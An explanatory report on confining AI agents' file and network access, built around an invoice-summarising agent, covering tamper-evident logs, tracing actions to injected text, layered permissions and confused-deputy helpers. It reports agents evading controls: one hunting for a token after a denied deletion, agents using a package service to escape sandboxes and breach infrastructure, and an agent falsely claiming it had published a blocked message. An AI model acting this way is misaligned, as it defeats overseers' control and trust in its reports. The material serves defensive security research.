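Each log entry's fingerprint depends on the previous one, so changing an entry changes its fingerprint and all later ones. Somebody who controls the whole log could recalculate them, so another party has to keep a recent fingerprint for comparison. A digital signature shows whose key signed the entries.

These methods protect entries after the software has written them, but they don't show that the entries were true or complete. Dai and colleagues made a harness omit the model's reply from its record in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in another 14. The harness's own hash chain passed verification in all 28. Zhao proves that the log of a run with an unrecorded action can be identical to the log of a run in which the action never happened, so no check of that log alone can tell the two runs apart.

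Finding such gaps requires a second record that the harness doesn't control. Dai and colleagues kept a ledger of the messages to and from the model, the processes that started and the files that changed. They then compared it with the harness's record, treating anything found only in the ledger as an omission and anything found only in the harness's record as an invention or alteration.

With rules fixed in advance, this comparison found 64 of 66 deliberate changes. The check for inventions flagged none of 84 unaltered records, while the check for omissions flagged 15, all because SWE-agent had dropped calls. On a similar set, without the ledger, one model detected 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered ones, and groups of three people, deciding by majority, detected 37%. None of the 16 agent frameworks examined kept a record that an outsider could check without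 trusting the framework.

The kernel's log on Ana's laptop could be the second record, preferably with a copy on a server where neither she nor her agent can change it. If the log showed a write to the team folder that matched no file-tool call, an investigator would know to look for a script or another program.

### Tracing an action to one passage

Complete logs show the order of events more easily than their cause. Suppose they show that the agent read invoice 17 and then opened the credentials. The instruction to open them may have been in invoice 17, but it could also have been in invoice 4, because the earlier invoices were still in the model's input when it made that call.

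A distinctive value can help identify which document caused a file action. If the path of the credentials file appears in only one invoice, the agent probably got it there. An instruction to copy "the cloud credentials" would not leave this clue, because a model can generate the usual path without reading it in a document.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log an agent's reasoning, including how retrieved information influenced its decisions. But the model writes that reasoning and may leave out the influence or describe it wrongly. Asking another model to read the log has a similar weakness. In Dai and colleagues' main experiment, three models correctly named the fault behind a task in 74% to 91% of runs, but overstated by 18 to 55 percentage points the share of their evidence that had support beyond the agent's own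 words.

A more direct test is to repeat the task with and without the suspected passage x and compare how often the action a occurs:

effect of x = P(a | input with x) − P(a | input without x)

Estimating each probability requires several runs, since a model can respond differently to the same input. If the agent opened the credentials in nine of ten runs with invoice 17 and in none of ten without it, the invoice would very likely be able to cause the action. The test can also miss a cause if two invoices contain the same instruction, because removing either one might change nothing. Li and colleagues consider reliably tracing each action to the input that caused it one of the most urgent open problems.

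### Log size and privacy

Replaying a task requires the model's exact inputs, which take up space and may contain secrets. Dai and colleagues' ledger needed 1.08 times as much space as the records it checked. The version they stored took 2.78 times as much, because two harnesses rewrote their whole record at every step.

If the agent reads Ana's credentials, a full transcript will contain them too. Li and colleagues found that content fetched during a task remained in the transcript afterwards in all 15 runs, and that deleting an agent's note left a copy there. Surapani and colleagues warn that a complete log is a valuable target and recommend encrypting it, restricting access and limiting how long organisations keep it. The IETF draft advises services to log an identifier or hash of a token instead of the token itself.

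*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes different views for different readers. Ana would see the important steps, while an auditor could also see policy versions and the scope of credentials. A firm could store encrypted copies of the model's inputs for a few weeks, in case it needs to replay a task, and keep the much smaller records of file actions for longer.

### What the firm can do with the records

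An audit record doesn't stop the action it describes. By the time somebody reads that the agent opened a credentials file, a thief may already have used the credentials, so the record's benefit depends on how quickly the firm reacts. An alert when the agent opens the file might give the firm time to replace the credentials before anybody misuses them.

Some systems record an action at the same point where they check whether to allow it. Only the check can prevent an action, but recording it there ensures that the log includes the actions that pass through the check. In Nian and colleagues' tests, checking an action in advance and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

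After an incident, the records help the firm choose a remedy. If a supplier's text caused the leak, the firm can search other sessions for the same text. Blocking the supplier would not help if the agent made a mistake without outside influence. The records can also list the files that need repair, but restoring them requires their old contents. YoloFS keeps those contents alongside its session journal, while an ordinary log does not.

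The firm can use the records to revise the agent's permissions. If the agent has worked for months without needing to change an invoice, an administrator could make the invoice folder read-only. Repeated refusals of legitimate requests would suggest that a rule is too strict. Past use can mislead, though, because an attack that nobody noticed would look in the records like access the agent needed.

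## Combining the controls on one task

If past records suggest a tighter rule for Ana's agent, an administrator can put it in the file permissions, a mandatory policy, the permissions for a single task or the labels on files. Each control has gaps that another may cover, so together they can confine the agent more closely than any one alone, provided they all check the same operation and no other program lets the agent bypass them.

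### What a bounded side effect is

The side effects of a task are bounded if they stay within a set fixed beforehand, whatever the model outputs. Let m be everything the model outputs during the task, E(m) the resulting side effects and B the fixed set. Then:

E(m) ⊆ B, for every possible m

"Beforehand" means before the model reads any text an outsider could have written. The condition covers every possible output, so a model that usually behaves well does not satisfy it. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a check correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time, attackers can exploit the remaining 1%.

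A bound can be too wide to be useful. For example, Ana's own permissions on her laptop already bound what her agent can do there. A good bound allows little beyond what the task needs, but it can still allow harmful results. If the agent may write one summary, the bound B includes a summary with a false total.

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, separates two events that a single attack success rate combines:

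- C = 1 if the model requests an action outside the task's authority.
- H = 1 if C = 1 and the service carries out the request.

Access control can reduce H without changing C. Hagverdiyev took requests that five small models had made after reading hostile text and submitted each one, unchanged, under four sets of access rules. The models went outside the task 2,054 times in about 6,400 decisions. With a broad token, the service carried out 1,649 of these requests, and the rest failed for other reasons. With any of the three sets of rules limited to the task, it carried out none. Only the access rules varied, so they caused the difference. Researchers had specified the permitted actions for all 128 scenarios, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone could derive a good B from a request like Ana's.

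### The rule as a conjunction

Let a be an operation and ℓ the label on the data that the agent is using. The combined rule is:

allow(a, ℓ) = D(a) ∧ M(a) ∧ G(a) ∧ L(a, ℓ)

D stands for the owner's permissions, M for the mandatory rule, G for the task grant and L for the label check. The symbol ∧ means "and". A sandbox that the agent cannot loosen belongs under M. Since L depends on what the agent has already read, B is, strictly speaking, a set of permitted sequences of operations. For example, a write that was acceptable may become unacceptable once the agent has opened a secret file.

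If A is the set of operations allowed so far and an administrator adds a restriction that permits only the operations in R, the new allowed set is A ∩ R. Everything in that set was already in A, so even a badly written restriction cannot widen access. *Linux Security Module Framework* (2002) states that a security module "can really only say 'no'". SELinux and Landlock both work this way.

A task that needs the operations T can finish only if T ⊆ A ∩ R, so one missing permission blocks it. Wrongful refusals also accumulate across layers. If each of four layers independently stopped 5% of legitimate tasks, about 19% would fail (1 − 0.95⁴). *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) found that a combination of policy checks and a sandbox denied 11.1% of harmless tasks.

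A refusal may also change what the agent tries next. At PocketOS, the agent lacked permission to delete a storage volume, so it searched for a token that would work. A new restriction cannot give the agent more permissions, but it can lead the agent to try a harmful operation that is still permitted.

Approvals need a limited place in the rule. In Flowsh, Kim and colleagues let the user approve exceptions to the label check, but the underlying sandbox always blocks what it forbids. If P means that Ana has approved the operation and ∨ means "or", the same principle gives:

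D ∧ M ∧ G ∧ (L ∨ P)

If the rule were (D ∧ M ∧ G ∧ L) ∨ P, her approval (P) could override all the other conditions, and one careless answer could release her SSH key.

### Ana's task, step by step

Suppose an administrator configures Ana's laptop as follows:

- The harness runs in a mandatory domain that can read the invoices and create files in the team folder.
- Scripts run in a narrower domain that can read the invoices but write only to a scratch folder. They can reach the network only through a proxy that checks labels.
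- Neither domain can open the SSH key or cloud credentials, or change a hook script.
- The task grant allows reads inside the invoice folder and the creation of one file, `summary.txt`, in the team folder.
- The invoices have the label "untrusted, readable by the team". The team folder accepts data with this label, but hook scripts and web addresses do not.

After the agent has read an invoice, the four rules give these answers:

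| Step | Owner's permissions | Mandatory rule | Task grant | Label check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoices | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read the SSH key | Yes | No | No | Yes | Refused |
| Change a hook script | Yes | No | No | No | Refused |
| Save the summary | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Send the summary to a web address | Not applicable | Yes | No | No | Refused |

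The label check lets the agent read the SSH key because labels restrict what the agent does with data afterwards. The refusals that look redundant still matter because the harness applies the task grant, G, only to tool calls. When a script performs the operation, nothing evaluates G, which has the same effect as if G had permitted the operation. The next table therefore assumes that a script attempts every step except saving the summary, which only the harness's file tool can do.

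| Step | Layer that decides | What happens without that layer | What the logs record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoices | Owner's permissions | The agent could also read a colleague's private file in the same folder | The path, the process and the label that the data carries |
| Read the SSH key | Mandatory rule | The script reads the key and can pass it to the model | The refused access, with the path and the script's domain |
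| Change a hook script | Mandatory rule | The label check holds the change for Ana's approval | The refused write and the script's domain |
| Save the summary | Task grant | The agent could create files under other names in the team folder | The tool call, path, grant, label and a hash of the contents |
| Send the summary to a web address | Label check at the proxy | The data leaves the laptop, and Ana cannot take it back | The destination, the label and the refusal |

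A false total passes all four checks, but staging would give Ana a chance to notice it before the summary reaches the team folder. The set B must also include disclosure to the model's provider, which is easy to overlook. Unless the model runs on Ana's laptop, the provider receives the text of every invoice the agent reads.

Layers can fail together if they depend on the same fact. Suppose Ana once copied her cloud credentials into the invoice folder. The owner's permissions, the mandatory rule and the task grant all allow the agent to read the copy, the last two because they depend on the folder. Only the label check can still keep the credentials out of the summary, and it works if the copy has a default label that lets only Ana read it. If a rule labels everything in the folder as readable by the team, the label check fails too.

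### When layers refer to different things

Requiring all four checks to pass assumes that they concern the same operation, but the checks identify operations differently. A task grant identifies a path and a session, SELinux uses the file's type and the process's domain, and a person approves a line of text. If two tasks run in the same domain, the kernel cannot apply a different grant to each, so each task needs its own domain or sandbox.

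*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) traces many attacks on coding agents to a check that approves a name when the effect depends on the object that name refers to. Commey's system, ZTAC, runs the agent in a sandbox and passes its requests to a broker outside it. The broker finds the actual file, program or network address, decides whether to allow the request, and checks again when it carries out the request.

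Commey found and fixed eight flaws in ZTAC itself, and seven were mismatches of this kind. In one, the broker required approval to read any file with more than one name, but the sandbox around scripts compared only names, so a script could read a secret file under its second name without approval. In another, a person approved a git commit and the agent then added different content before using the approval. ZTAC now ties a commit approval to the exact content waiting to be committed.

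An ordinary command sandbox with a list of allowed tools failed to stop 56 of 74 scripted attacks. ZTAC failed to stop two and held 14 for a person to review. The two attacks that succeeded against ZTAC each sent a disguised secret to a permitted address. ZTAC also stopped three of seven ordinary workflows, including one that created a Python virtual environment. Commey developed both the defence and the attacks, and notes that adding more attacks kept revealing new mismatches.

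Overlapping layers can also hide each other's faults during testing. ZTAC has two defences against a folder that changes between the check and the use. Removing either one alone did not increase the number of successful attacks, but removing both did. A tester who switched off only one layer at a time might wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

### Permitted actions that leak together

Two operations can each satisfy the rule and still leak data together. Suppose another of Ana's agents uses her cloud credentials for an upload and leaves a log containing them in the scratch folder. The invoice agent is allowed to read that folder and write the summary, so it could copy the credentials into the summary. The owner's permissions, mandatory rules and task grants can all allow each step, because none of them records what the log contains. A label on the log would stop the leak if the label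 was still attached when the invoice agent read the file.

Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, tested this problem on 12 five-step attacks and 12 ordinary programming workflows. Even an idealised policy missed 4 of the attacks because it judged every action separately. A simple yes-or-no taint rule blocked 10 of the ordinary workflows. The team's system, which tracks trust and sensitivity separately and records the origin of shared files, blocked all 12 attacks and none of the workflows, but the test set was small and the team wrote it themselves.

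Labels do not catch every combination. Suppose the firm's shared agent may reveal average salaries but not individual ones. An employee who learns the average for ten people, x, and for nine of them, y, can calculate the tenth person's salary as 10x − 9y. Both averages have the same harmless label. Surapani and colleagues call limits on such accumulation "aggregation bounds" and list them among the main unsolved problems in authorising agents. Ana's grant includes a simple aggregation bound, which allows the agent to create only one file.

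### Helpers as new deputies

A confined agent often relies on a helper outside its sandbox, such as a proxy that sends requests or a program that records git commits. The helper has rights that the agent lacks and uses them at the agent's request. If the agent was not entitled to cause the action, the helper is a confused deputy.

Adding a helper is not a pure restriction, because it can make a previously impossible operation possible. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, measured the effect on a coding agent that had to send a status report to an approved service. A guard checked each tool call, and a sandbox blocked all network access. A mediator outside the sandbox then sent every request that the guard approved. Two of the four ordinary and seven attack tasks illustrate the conflict: the report had to reach the service, but hidden instructions could make the agent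 add a secret to it. The researchers ran every task twice:

| Controls | Attack runs that caused harm | Ordinary runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 |
| Guard | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 |
| The same, with a check for secret lines | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 |

The mediator restored the useful uploads, but it also restored the leaks. Web requests had previously had to pass both the guard and the sandbox. With the mediator, they had to pass only the guard, which checked only the destination. The extra check refused any request that contained a complete line from a secret file. In a larger set of tasks, it missed two leaks in 36 attack runs because the agent had sent the secret value without the rest of its line.

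Singh and Srinivasa also tried a stricter rule that accepted only a few exact public messages. It blocked both attack runs, but it also blocked both ordinary runs because the agent had written a line break in a different form. A version that allowed such differences delivered the ordinary messages and still blocked the attacks. This method suits a fixed status message better than Ana's summary, whose text nobody knows in advance. After each of the four refusals under the exact rule, the agent claimed to have published the message, so only the receiving service's records showed what had arrived.

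*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a real incident that also involved a helper, in this case a shared service for downloading software packages. OpenAI was running agents in internal training and evaluation with some of the model's safeguards disabled. The sandboxes restricted direct internet access but let the agents use the service. The agents got it to make other internet requests for them and used its shared storage to communicate between sandboxes. They compromised the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, although no outside attacker was directing them.

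An agent can also misuse a proxy that adds a hidden credential to the agent's requests. In an example from *Aegis OS* (2026), the agent uses the user's GitHub token this way to publish private code on a public GitHub page. Git can be a deputy too, because it needs to write to repository records that the agent is not allowed to change directly. In Commey's tests, the sandbox alone could not stop an allowed git command from rewriting the repository's settings, so the broker also had to filter the command's options.

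A safe helper therefore has to apply the requesting agent's limits before using its own rights. For a request to send data d to destination r, the rule could be:

send(r, d) = H(r) ∧ G(r, d) ∧ L(r, label of d)

H contains the destinations the helper may contact, G contains the requests the agent's task permits, and L contains the label rule. To apply G, the helper must know which agent is asking. *Aegis OS* gives each sandbox its own connection, tied to that agent's identity, so a program inside the sandbox cannot claim a different identity.

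### When the file server identifies only Ana

The team's file server checks each request against its own permissions for Ana, even if her agent sent it. The laptop's domains, grants and labels normally have no effect on the server. If the agent used her SSH key to log in to another computer with access to the drive, the server would let it delete any file that Ana may delete.

The local checks therefore have to cover every route to the server, including other machines and copied credentials. It would be safer to give the agent its own account on the server, one that can create files in one folder but cannot delete or replace any. The server would then enforce part of B itself, and its log would identify the agent. Ordinary write permission on a folder is too broad, because on a typical Unix server it also allows deletion.

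### Where to enforce the limits

The kernel is the best place to enforce limits on local files because it applies them to scripts and compiled programs as well as tool calls. Jing tested the same configuration with and without an operating-system sandbox. Attacks succeeded in 30.8% of cases without the sandbox and 7.7% with it. The lower figure relies partly on a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran 66 of the attacks against the real sandbox, the success rate was almost the same, but many individual results differed.

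But the kernel often lacks the information needed to enforce a rule. Zheng and colleagues classified 1,361 rules from software projects' instruction files and found that 45% could be enforced using only system events and their order. Another 38% depended on file contents, and 17% concerned matters such as how the agent explained its reasoning. The kernel also cannot distinguish an upload from a deletion inside an encrypted connection to an online service.

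The harness has more of that information, so it can allow a new summary but refuse to replace an old one, and explain the refusal to the agent. The case for enforcing in the harness is strongest when the agent has no shell and every tool performs one well-defined operation, because no script can then bypass the check, provided the tools work correctly. This setup would suit Ana's invoices better than a programming project, where the agent has to run code it has just written.

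Enforcing controls at the planning stage can prevent a dangerous combination before its first step. Christodorescu and colleagues describe two systems, CaMeL and FIDES, in which the agent first writes its plan as code. Ordinary software can then check which data would reach which tool. For Ana, the plan could specify that only the total from each invoice goes into the summary, so that no step lets an invoice's contents determine which other file the agent uses. Singh and Srinivasa cite a result in which CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on the AgentDojo benchmark with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

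This approach needs tools whose effects are clear from the plan. A step called "add these totals" is easy to analyse, but "run this Python script" may do almost anything. Software outside the model also needs to enforce the plan. When Jing told three language models to require approval before dangerous actions and then asked them to judge proposed operations, they permitted 78% of the dangerous ones.

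Ana's outer limit on local files belongs in the kernel, because it must also hold when the agent runs a script. The harness can set narrower limits for each task, and a plan can reduce the number of requests those limits have to refuse. *AgentKernel* (2026) uses information from the harness to set limits in the kernel. It derives a list of permitted operations from the agent's intent and the origin of its data, then installs the list in the kernel before the tool starts. Ana's harness could use this method to let a PDF program open one invoice and nothing else in her home directory. But if the harness mistakenly translated "this invoice" into "the whole home directory", the task grant would no longer keep the PDF program away from her other files.
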